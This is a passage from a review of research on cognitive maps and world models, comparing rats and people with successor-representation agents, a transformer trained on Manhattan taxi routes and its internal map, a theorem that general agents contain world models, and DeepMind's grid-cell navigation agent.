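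*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in grid versions of Tolman's mazes. The basic successor agent went straight to newly placed food but kept heading toward a new barrier. An algorithm that failed one of these tests failed it whatever its learning rate or other settings.

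Russek and colleagues fixed this failure by adding replay, in which the agent stores its past moves and learns from them again while it is idle. In the five-room maze, replaying the step from B to C would correct B's row without another walk. With enough replay, the agent passed the detour test too. Taking the detour immediately therefore rules out a fixed table of values or expected visits, but the agent might have updated its table during a rest instead of searching a map when it made its choice. They suggest shortening the rests, or filling them with a distracting task, to tell these explanations apart.

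### Which agent the rats and people resembled

In the Tartarus Maze, the model-based agents reached the goal most often and the model-free agents least often. When a gap blocked the learned route, the model-free agents tended to stay in the same area and often failed if the new path first led away from the goal. The successor agents made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

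To find out which of the three agents best predicted the choices of the rats and people, de Cothi and colleagues made each agent follow the path an individual had taken. At every step, they converted the agent's values into probabilities for the possible moves and recorded the probability of the move the individual had made. The successor agent gave the best predictions on 70% of human trials and 60% of rat trials.

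The successor agent had a large total advantage over the model-based agent, with a natural log likelihood ratio of 538.2 for people and 225.2 for rats. Averaged over the 4,500 human trials, the advantage was only about 0.12 per trial, which means the successor agent made a person's path about 13% more likely than the model-based agent did. The preference was consistent across individuals, but a typical path did not strongly favour either explanation.

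The researchers also let each agent run freely, 100 times for every person and rat, and compared the shapes of the paths. One measure combined how direct a path was with its overall direction. The other averaged the distance from each point on the person's or rat's path to the nearest point on the agent's path. On both measures, the successor agents' paths were closest to those of both species. The rats and people also occupied similar parts of the maze, with a correlation of 0.67.

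People's paths were closer to the model-based agent's during the first five trials on a new layout, and closer to the successor agent's during the last five. De Cothi's team suggest that people plan at first and then save effort by relying on stored experience. That is plausible, but the routes also became longer and more winding over the ten trials. People may instead have planned throughout, but less well on difficult routes.

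The main result has a similar problem. Before simulating a layout, the researchers trained each agent on all the paths the individual had taken on earlier layouts. The successor agent could learn that individual's habits, such as a preference for one side of the maze, while the model-based agent used only the layout and always planned the shortest route. An individual who had a map but also had habits, or who forgot where some of the gaps were, might therefore look more like the successor agent. The experiment shows that the successor representation was the best of three simple algorithms at predicting the paths, but it doesn't show that rats and people use one.

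Success rates were also a poor guide to the mechanism. Of the three agents, the model-based agent came closest to people in how often it reached the goal, but the successor agent better predicted people's moves.

### Is a successor representation a map?

A successor representation stores relations between places in an allocentric frame and can guide the agent to a goal it has never pursued. Many researchers call it a predictive map for these reasons. Rearranging the formula for M gives T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, so anyone with a complete and accurate table could work out the one-step connections between rooms. The ordinary successor agent never does this calculation, which is why it fails when a door is closed.

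The connections recovered this way depend on how the agent has behaved. If it always goes from A to B, the row for A becomes 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, where the final 0 means that the agent is not expected to visit E from A. The table no longer shows the door from A to E, although the door is still open. If the experimenter puts a large amount of food in E, an agent in A can still choose E because it compares B and E directly. An agent one room earlier, deciding whether to enter A, would ignore the new food.

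Russek and colleagues built a test around this weakness. Their agents first learned to go to one reward and then discovered a larger one in a part of the maze that their usual route avoided. A successor agent that recalculated its table from one-step connections before every choice could pass the detour test, but it still went to the smaller reward because it combined correctly learned connections with its old habits. A full model-based search does not have this problem because it considers the best action in each place, whatever the agent used to do there.

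Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, from a predictive representation, which stores the answers to certain questions. The successor representation stores where the agent will probably go if it keeps behaving as before, so it doesn't directly show where the agent could go if a door closed.

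Whether this table is a map depends on the definition. It is not a metric map, because it has no distances or angles and two rooms on either side of a thin wall may be far apart in it. It is closer to a summary of a graph, with the connections blended and weighted by past behaviour. Gallistel's broad definition could include it if the agent uses it to plan its movements. Of the abilities expected of a map, the table supports reaching new goals but not taking immediate detours. People may share this limitation to some degree. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which people had trouble adjusting when the connections between states changed.

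### Rats that learned the maze before there was food

The psychologist Hugh Blodgett described latent learning in rats in 1929. In the best-known version, which Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, each rat ran a maze once a day. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, one never did, and one found food there only from day 11 onward.

Until then, the rats in the last group had made many more wrong turns than the rewarded rats, but from day 12 onwards they did just as well, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data. A single meal could hardly have taught them the whole route. Tolman concluded that reward affects whether an animal shows what it has learned, rather than whether it learns (Ormrod, 2008).

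Latent learning is strong evidence against the simplest model-free explanation. A Q-learning agent that explores without reward learns nothing, because every door has a value of zero. But a successor agent passes easily, because it builds its table of expected visits while exploring and then only has to learn where the food is. The result therefore shows that the rats had learned something about how places connect, but not whether they could plan a new route through them.

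It is also uncertain whether the rats learned without reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, lists as an error the claim that these experiments unequivocally prove learning without reward. For example, being taken out of the maze might itself be rewarding. If the rats were always taken out at the end of the maze, they could have learned to go there before any food appeared.

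*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes a later experiment by Karn and Munn. One group of rats explored a maze until they reached the empty place where food would later be. Another group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The first group later learned faster than the second. The second group still did better than rats that had not explored at all, so ending up at the future food site cannot explain the whole benefit of exploring.

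Menezes and colleagues reproduced this order with successor agents in a simulated maze and an open grid. After 50 trials without reward, all the agents that had explored learned to reach the goal faster than agents that had not. Agents whose exploration had always ended at the future goal learned fastest, because their tables of expected visits were already biased towards it. An agent that replayed stored moves but had no such table did not show these differences.

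This is good evidence that a successor representation can produce the details of latent learning, although the simulation needed an extra step. When exploration always ended at one place, the program repeatedly replayed a move from that place to itself, to represent the time a rat spends confined there. Agents without this step failed to master the task, so some of the advantage may come from how the researchers represented confinement.

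Replay can also produce latent learning without a successor table or a search. *Phasor Agents (2026)* tested a network of simulated oscillators in a version of Tolman's task. Immediately after exploring without reward, the network succeeded in 39.4% of attempts with an offline replay phase and 6.5% without one. Dyna-Q, a Q-learning agent that stores its past moves exactly and replays them, reached 65.8%, so a good memory for individual moves worked better here than a compressed representation of the maze.

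### Objects that the agent had seen but never looked for

Modern neural networks often learn only what their current task requires. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether navigation agents also learn the positions of things they pass on the way to something else.

Each of their mazes was a grid of small rooms containing 20 objects. The agent could see only the 5 by 5 squares around it, and a cue indicated which object to find. During training, 15 of the objects in each maze served as goals. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. These five differed from maze to maze, so an agent could learn from other mazes what it meant to look for a red sphere, for example, but had to learn the sphere's location in the current maze in passing.

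The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In one, a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, learned to imitate the best moves in 100 mazes of 25 rooms. It received the maze's number and a view made of text characters. In the other, an agent learned from reward and images in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms, and had to find five objects in a row in the same maze. Both versions trained the network to reproduce what it had seen, so it could not ignore the objects that were not goals.

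The agents could reach their training goals from new starting places, which shows that they had learned more than a fixed set of paths. They were much worse at finding the held-out objects, even though the maze was familiar. They sometimes found these objects, but an agent can do that by exploring until the object comes into view.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agents a form of episodic memory. During both training and testing, their program retrieved records of earlier visits and added them to the agent's current input. Across the tasks, it retrieved between three and seven episodes, at least one of which contained relevant information. They call this "oracle retrieval" because the program selected useful episodes for the agent.

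Retrieval significantly improved the search for held-out objects in both versions, but both still succeeded much less often than with trained goals. Larger training batches or longer sequences alone had little effect on the imitating agent, except when the original sequences were very short. The reward-trained agent did poorly on held-out objects, even with retrieval, when trained with only one goal per episode or on 100 mazes instead of 3,072. Finding several objects in the same maze probably taught the agent to use what it had just seen, and it could then use a retrieved episode in the same way.

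The agents could have improved without assembling their memories into a map. In the imitation version, the program retrieved only episodes that took place in the same maze, included the target object, and began at or near the agent's current position. The agent could have followed the old path until the object came into view. An experimenter could rule this out by supplying two episodes that each cover only part of the way, so that the agent would have to join them to reach the object.

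Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows that the failures without retrieval are also open to interpretation. They trained a transformer on 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 input symbols with output symbols. The network saw every pair in the definitions, but for some codebooks it never practised encoding messages with certain pairs. Afterwards it could recite the definitions. It could also encode messages with the unpractised pairs when the definition was in its input, but it scored close to zero when it had to do so from memory.

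The network had the information but could not use it for a task it had not practised. The same may be true of the maze agents, so their poor performance does not prove they hadn't learned where the held-out objects were. A probe could test this by predicting the position of an unseen held-out object from the network's activity. The probe would have to be tested in mazes not used to fit it, because otherwise it could itself learn the objects' positions from the maze's number.

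## A transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as sequences of compass directions, to find out whether they would recover the street map. The networks nearly always proposed a legal turn, but the researchers concluded from other tests that the underlying maps were incoherent. In 2026 another group looked inside the best of these networks and found an accurate map. The case therefore bears on how much can be concluded from behaviour alone about whether a network has an internal map.

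### Learning from turns

The street plan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride is written as the names of the origin and destination intersections, followed by a list of directions such as N, E or SW and an end marker. The network learns to predict each item from everything before it. It receives no coordinates, distances or pictures. It could use the ride so far to work out where the taxi is, or it could simply learn which turns tend to follow which.

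Vafa and colleagues trained separate networks on three kinds of route:

- **Shortest paths** joined the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides by the shortest route (2.9 million rides).
- **Noisy shortest paths** did the same after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic would (31 million rides).
- **Random walks** started at a random intersection and took every turn at random (91 million rides).

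All three networks did very well on the tests that researchers normally used. Nearly 100% of their top-ranked turns were legal, meaning that a street left the current intersection in that direction. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, they produced valid rides 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the rides from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-path network, 92% for the noisy one and 99% for the random-walk one, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

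### Why legal turns are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network whose predictions are exactly right after every possible history has recovered the rules completely. But a network can nearly always predict a legal next move without representing anything about the position. In one simple game, two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full.

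The researchers took their own tests from the theory of automata. A deterministic finite automaton is a set of states with fixed rules for where each move leads from each state. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection together with the destination. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. The tests therefore check that rides ending in the same state allow the same continuations, as they should (compression), and that rides ending in different states differ in at least one (distinction).

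This example uses a straight two-way street with junctions A, B and C from west to east, and ignores the destination. A network that had memorised a first turn for each starting point, and otherwise learned only to reverse its last turn, would propose only legal turns, because a taxi on a two-way street can always go back the way it came.

| Ride so far | Taxi is now at | Legal next turns | Turns the network allows |
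|---|---|---|---|
| From A: East | B | East, West | West |
| From C: West | B | East, West | East |
| From B: East | C | West | West |

The network fails compression on the rides from A and from C. Both end at B, but it allows only West after the first and only East after the second. It fails distinction on the rides from A and from B, which end at B and C. "West, West" is legal from C, where it leads to A, but from B it would take the taxi off the end of the street. The network allows the same continuations after both rides because both ended with a turn to the East. It would still get a perfect score on a test that checked only the next turn it ranks highest.

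### Scoring the taxi networks

A trained network gives every turn at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1%. To test compression, they took two rides ending in the same state and generated 30 complete continuations after one of them. The pair passed only if the network also allowed every turn of every continuation after the other ride.

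The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another, such as "West, West" for C and B. Recall is the share of these that the network allows after a ride ending in the first state and rejects after a ride ending in the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network allows after the first ride but not the second that are legal only from the first state.

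| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half of the states. It scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its mistakes came later in the continuations.

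These scores depend on the threshold. When it is lowered from 1% to one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall drops to 0.11 because nearly every turn now counts as allowed. The test rides were also random walks, filtered to remove turns to which the network assigned a very low probability, so the networks trained on shortest paths were tested on unfamiliar histories. Even so, those networks did worse than the random-walk network on compression at every threshold tried.

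Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. A network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Championship games, like shortest routes, leave out most of what the rules allow, so a network trained only on them has less chance to learn that different openings can lead to the same board.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

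Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each network's rides. They had each network generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then used a program to look for a map on which those rides would be possible. The program kept the intersections in their real places and used real streets wherever it could. When a ride took a turn that does not exist, the program added the street that let the ride continue longest before the next conflict.

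The map from the random-walk network contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Even with such streets, the program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides when it allowed at most four streets from each intersection and none longer than half a mile. For comparison, the researchers took correct rides and randomly changed one direction in as many of them as the network had got wrong. The map from these rides looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not isolated slips of that kind, although this does not prove that a wrong map caused them.

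The detour test resembles the barrier experiments with rats, but the experimenters forced the taxi off its route instead of closing the road. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one from which the taxi could still reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
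|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

An average ride in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of such rides would include at least one, and the success rate fell by 30 percentage points. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make a ride fail. The random-walk network handled detours much better, but it completed only 51% of rides when the experimenters forced it, at 75% of steps, to take the legal turn it ranked lowest.

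Later studies changed the training. The original random-walk network was trained for only one pass through the data, but *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks had generally not finished improving by then, and that deeper networks did substantially better. It also limited the test to start and end points at most 50 steps apart, so that a failure to plan a long route would not be mistaken for a faulty map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several turns at once improved the network's compression score.

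### The map inside the network

A network might take illegal turns because its map is wrong, or because its map is good but it tracks its position on it poorly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map inside the random-walk network. They computed a characteristic pattern for each intersection by averaging the network's internal activity over many visits and subtracting the average over all intersections. By matching the activity on new rides to these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections on at least 90% of visits.

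The researchers then swapped one intersection's pattern for another's in the network's activity. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn short of its destination, and intersection T is also one turn away but needs a different turn. The researchers removed the pattern for X and added the pattern for T. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been right at T. It never did so without the swap, and it did so in 8% of trials when they used the patterns of random intersections. So the network uses this record of its position to choose its turns.

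The researchers tested for streets by inserting an intersection's pattern, feeding in a turn and recording which of the 4,516 patterns grew most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, the pattern that grew most was that of the correct next intersection. In a separate test, probes correctly predicted where each legal turn would lead 89.2% of the time, from intersections they had not been fitted on.

The network also keeps a running estimate of where it is. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position patterns from earlier steps of a ride, their accuracy in reading the current intersection from the network's activity fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing an equally large random part of the activity made no difference. This is a form of path integration, but it works from street to street instead of by distance and angle.

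A separate part of the network's activity works like a compass pointing towards the destination. Removing it cut the share of long rides that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of the turns were still legal. The network's ability to follow the streets is therefore separate from its ability to head for a goal.

The map is at least a graph. It may be more, because an intersection's pattern predicts its latitude and longitude very accurately (R² = 0.988, against about 0.5 for an untrained network). However, Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses these coordinates.

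### How a good map produces bad turns

The network stores its thousands of intersection patterns in a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may propose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of the situations in the training data. They make up 5.4% of the situations in the rides between random pairs, but account for 57.4% of the rides that left the street plan.

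Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so when the network confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal. This helps explain how almost 100% of its next turns can be legal even though it sometimes loses track of where it is.

Beckmann and colleagues also raise a serious objection to the compression test. Of the 146 pairs of rides they examined, 94 failed the test, yet in every pair the network's activity showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both rides. When they kept the rides the same and moved only the destination further away, the average score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test evidently measures how hard the rest of the ride is as well as whether the network recognises that two rides have reached the same place.

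When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, success on the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9% and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. Much of the failure remained, so the network may have problems besides losing its place, or the repair may have been incomplete.

The original conclusion fits the other two networks much better. With the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one, and their street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the 91% and 92% that the earlier probes scored on current position. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the earlier probes were fitted to the task and the later reading relied on average patterns. Both networks did have a working compass, which may be enough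 for an ordinary ride but not for recovering from a detour.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

The taxi study suggests that an agent can perform well without a good map. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that anyone who can watch its choices can recover that model.

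The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always chooses the same action for the same history and goal. Richens and colleagues define a model as an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state.

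A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". Its depth is the number of subgoals, and a goal can also offer a choice between several such lists. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For n above 1, the error in the recovered model is then at most

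|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.7, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.07. With a failure rate of 90%, the bound is the same at depth 901. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

### How choices reveal the model

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent will push it ten times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. The experimenter repeats the offer for every r from 0 to 10.

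When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so the best agent chooses that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. The best agent switches at this point only if the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes, so the experimenter learns this range from the agent's choices, without touching the door. Deeper goals allow more pushes, which narrow the range. In the version of the proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one subgoal for the opening choice and two for each push.

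A less reliable agent has a less exact switching point between the bets. With a failure rate of 50%, it may take either bet when r is 6 or 7, because the worse bet is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must still take the better bet when r is 5 or less, or 8 or more.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To get through a door on the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would choose the left door over the right whether their chances were 60% and 30% or 90% and 10%, so an observer cannot infer the probabilities from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from an agent that is optimal for immediate goals.

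They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. In this environment, at least, good average performance was still enough to recover models that were accurate on average. The models' error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

### What behaviour can prove

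The taxi study and the theorem do not conflict, because the taxi networks accept only one kind of goal, finishing at a named intersection. Such goals have depth 1, and the theorem's bound gives no information at that depth. Govoni and Romanczuk's tiny networks, with a single goal built into their weights, are even further from the theorem's conditions. If a taxi network could handle the either-or goals in the proof, any failure rate below 100% would imply an exact map, because a turn in a street plan has only one possible result, so P is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero.

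Competence on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying structure. The shortest-path network found the best route 97% of the time but could barely handle one detour. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up by Vafa and others, describes a network that predicted the paths of planets accurately. When the researchers tested how it extrapolated to forces, it produced a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

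Failure is also poor evidence that an agent has no map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a good model but plan badly, and a probe might then find a model that their method misses. The random-walk network comes close to this case. Beckmann and colleagues also trained smaller networks on random walks and found that they handled detours better than the large one (77.5% against 63.1%). The maps were about equally good, but the smaller networks lost track of their location less often.

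Even when the theorem applies, it does not show where the model is or what form it takes. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, since the probabilities could be worked out from the table. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The interventions on the taxi network therefore provide evidence that no test of behaviour could.

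If the taxi network had ignored the new position or made random turns after researchers edited its internal activity, the experiment would have counted against an internal map. It therefore seems too pessimistic to object that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such an edit already assumes that it has a causal model.

Other researchers have questioned how realistic the theorem's conditions are. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below 50%, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to using a single failure rate for all goals. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses from its current state and goal alone, then for any limit on the failure rate, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. This is less damaging to the original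 theorem than it may seem, because such an agent cannot remember, for example, how many times it has pushed a door. The original theorem allows the agent to use its whole history and fixes the depth in advance.

Their practical point is stronger. A real agent may know some parts of its environment well and others badly, and one weak spot can ruin a guarantee that has to cover everything. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For a failure rate below 50% on those goals, the error is at most

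1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With the earlier figures of 0.7, 101 and 10%, this comes to about 0.03, less than half the original bound. The second term does not shrink as the goals get deeper, so if the agent remains unreliable, some uncertainty remains however long the test is. Certifying a transition also requires knowing its true probability, so the method can check an agent's knowledge only of a street plan that is already known.

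## DeepMind's navigation agent with grid-like units

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier maze agent built by the AI company DeepMind. Unlike the taxi networks, which were never told where they were, this agent included a network trained to report its position and heading. A second network received the first one's internal activity and learned to reach goals. About a quarter of the units examined in the first network became active in a hexagonal pattern, like the grid cells of the mammalian brain. The agent also took shortcuts, and Banino and colleagues credited the grid-like units with giving it a sense of distance and direction. Researchers still disagree about what the units' resemblance to grid cells proves.

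### How grid cells could point to a goal

Place cells fire when an animal is at a particular place, and head-direction cells fire when it faces a particular direction. Neuroscientists discovered grid cells in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module share a spacing and orientation, but their patterns are shifted relative to one another.

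*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement suits path integration. Within a module, the active cell and the animal's next movement determine which cell should become active next, wherever the animal is on the floor. If each cell fired at random places, the brain would have to learn the right update separately for every combination of active cells.

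In theory, grid cells could also supply the direction to a remembered goal. Suppose an animal in a straight corridor has two modules whose patterns repeat every 3 and 4 metres. The animal is 2 metres from the door, so it is 2 metres into both patterns. The goal is 7 metres from the door, which is 1 metre into the first pattern and 3 metres into the second. Subtracting the animal's positions in the patterns from the goal's gives −1 and 1. Because the first pattern repeats every 3 metres, −1 is equivalent to 2. Within 6 metres either way, only a displacement of 5 metres forwards fits both differences. Neuroscientists call navigating this way vector-based navigation. In 2018 they had little direct evidence that grid cells take part in it, and DeepMind built its agent to test the idea.

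### Teaching a network its position

In the first stage, a simulated rat wandered an empty square arena, 2.2 metres wide, for 15 seconds at a time. At each step, the network received the rat's forward speed and turning rate. A recurrent layer of 128 units combined these with its memory and passed the result through a layer of 512 simpler units to the outputs.

The outputs had to match the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. Banino and colleagues calculated the right answers from the rat's true position and heading. Place cell i had a randomly chosen centre μᵢ, and when the rat was at x, its target activity was

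cᵢ = exp(−|x − μᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − μⱼ|² / 2σ²)

This is a smooth bump, highest when the rat is at the cell's centre, with a width set by σ. Dividing by the sum makes the place cells' activities add up to 1. The network also received the correct pattern for its starting point. It learned path integration through supervised training, with the correct position as the target at every step.

After 15 seconds, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 centimetres for an untrained one. The researchers looked for grid-like units in the 512-unit layer. A hexagonal pattern matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150 degrees. The gridness score is roughly the worst match at the first two angles minus the best match at the other three. In total, 129 units (25.2%) scored above 0.37, a level that about 5% of randomly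 rearranged patterns would exceed. Other units resembled head-direction cells (10.2%) or border cells (8.7%), which fire along walls. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, the average share of grid-like units was 23%.

Grid-like units appeared only when training included dropout or a similar technique. Dropout is a common method that stops a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Here, it switched off a random half of the 512 units at each training step.

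### An agent that looks for goals

The full agent had to find a goal in simulated environments seen from ground level. A vision network estimated place-cell and head-direction activity from the current view, and the grid network received this estimate on about 5% of steps to correct its errors. The activity of the grid network's simpler units, which Banino and colleagues call the grid code, went to a second recurrent network that chose the actions. That network also received the view, the last reward and the last action.

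Whenever the agent reached the goal, the program saved its current grid code and supplied it to the second network from then on. The agent scored 10 points for each visit and then reappeared at a random location, so a score of 300 in a 90-second episode means 30 visits. The layout and the goal changed between episodes, so the agent had to find each new goal by exploring before it could return directly.

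Banino and colleagues compared the agent with grid-like units to two main control agents. One received the true activity of the simulated place and head-direction cells, for both its current position and the goal, instead of grid codes. The other, a standard reinforcement-learning agent called A3C, received no spatial code.

| Test | Grid agent | Place-cell agent | A3C agent | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
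| Open arena, hidden goal | 289 | 238 | – | – |
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Several rooms, doors changing at random | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger maze, 210 seconds | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | – |
| Sunburst shortcut maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | – |

The comparison with the human means little, because the human practised for 10 episodes and the agents trained for a billion steps. The comparison with the place-cell agent is more informative, because that agent did worse despite having perfect information about its position, so the form of the code mattered. Its best version used bumps with a standard deviation of only 7.5 centimetres. Bumps that narrow barely overlap when two places are far apart, so the code gives little indication of the distance between them.

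This does not show that the hexagonal pattern helped. The grid code spread position over hundreds of units, most of which were not grid-like. No control agent received a similarly spread-out code without hexagons, or simply its own coordinates and the goal's. Either comparison would have been a better test of whether the pattern itself was useful.

### Shortcuts through newly opened doors

Two of the mazes tested shortcuts. The first was a straightened version of Tolman's sunburst maze, with five parallel corridors between the start and the goal. Only the door to the fifth corridor was open until the agent first reached the goal, and then all five doors opened. The grid agent usually switched to the corridors that led most directly to the goal, while the control agents did not do so reliably. But all the agents had trained in mazes where the doors changed after every visit to the goal, so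 they had already practiced using newly opened doors, though not in this layout.

The second maze was a better test of novelty. It had a central room with three corridors on each side. During training, the corridor on the shortest route was closed at both ends, so the agent could not enter it or see inside. In the test, all the corridors opened after the first visit to the goal. The grid agent then took the short corridor, while the control agents kept to the longer routes they had learned. The experimenters had fixed the network's weights before the test, so the grid agent could not have learned the new route by further training.

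An agent that knows its own position and the goal's can produce both results by heading towards the goal and going around obstacles. Desert ants use the same information to travel between two feeders. The shortcuts are good evidence that the agent had a usable direction to the goal, but they don't show that it knew where the walls were or which rooms connected.

Another result weakly suggests that the agent did not know much about the layout. In a larger maze than it had trained in, the reward it expected from each position closely followed the straight-line distance to the goal. With a full map, its expected reward should instead have followed the walking distance, which can be much longer when a wall is in the way. This is not conclusive, because straight-line distance is a sensible guess where doors open and close at random. The researchers did not test whether they could read the walls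 or the connections between rooms from the agent's activity.

### Swapping and silencing the goal code

After an agent in the open arena had reached the goal six times, Banino and colleagues replaced its saved goal code with the grid code from a random place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, although there was no goal there. Like the desert ants' predictable errors, this mistake supports the claim that the agent steered by comparing two positions much more strongly than the shortcuts do. An agent they trained without any goal code did no better than A3C.

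The researchers could also use probes on the second network to read the distance and compass direction to the goal. In the rooms, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values was 0.44 higher for distance and 0.52 higher for direction than in the place-cell agent. The program supplied neither quantity, so the agent had learned to work them out.

To test whether the grid-like units in particular mattered, the researchers silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. The agent's average score was 126.1 when they silenced the most grid-like units, 152.5 when they silenced units at random, and 151.7 when they silenced units with several irregular patches of activity but no hexagonal pattern. Silencing the grid-like units therefore left the score about 17% lower than silencing either of the other groups.

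Banino and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because they had trained this agent with a random fifth of its goal code silenced, to help it cope with damage. That is plausible, but it also means that other units could do much of what the grid-like units did. Both comparison groups also excluded the units most strongly tuned to direction, and the researchers do not describe the same restriction for the grid-like group, so some of the difference may come from losing direction signals. The experiment silenced units only in the memory of the goal, so it did not test whether the agent needed grid-like units to track its own position.

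### What the designers supplied

DeepMind announced that grid-like representations had "spontaneously emerged" in the network. That is a fair description of the hexagonal patterns, which were not in the training target, but much of what made the agent's map useful came from the design.

The training target included the agent's position. The centres of the simulated place cells stayed the same from one maze to the next while the walls and goals changed, so the agent entered each maze with a ready-made coordinate frame. It could tell which way it was facing from distant buildings that looked the same in every episode. A fixed rule in the program saved the goal code when the agent reached the goal. The grid network learned only from the position targets, because the program prevented the rewards for reaching goals from changing its weights.

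The second network learned from reward how to turn a pair of codes into a direction and how to get around obstacles on the way. These are important achievements, but they involve using a coordinate system that was already in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent will form a map by itself.

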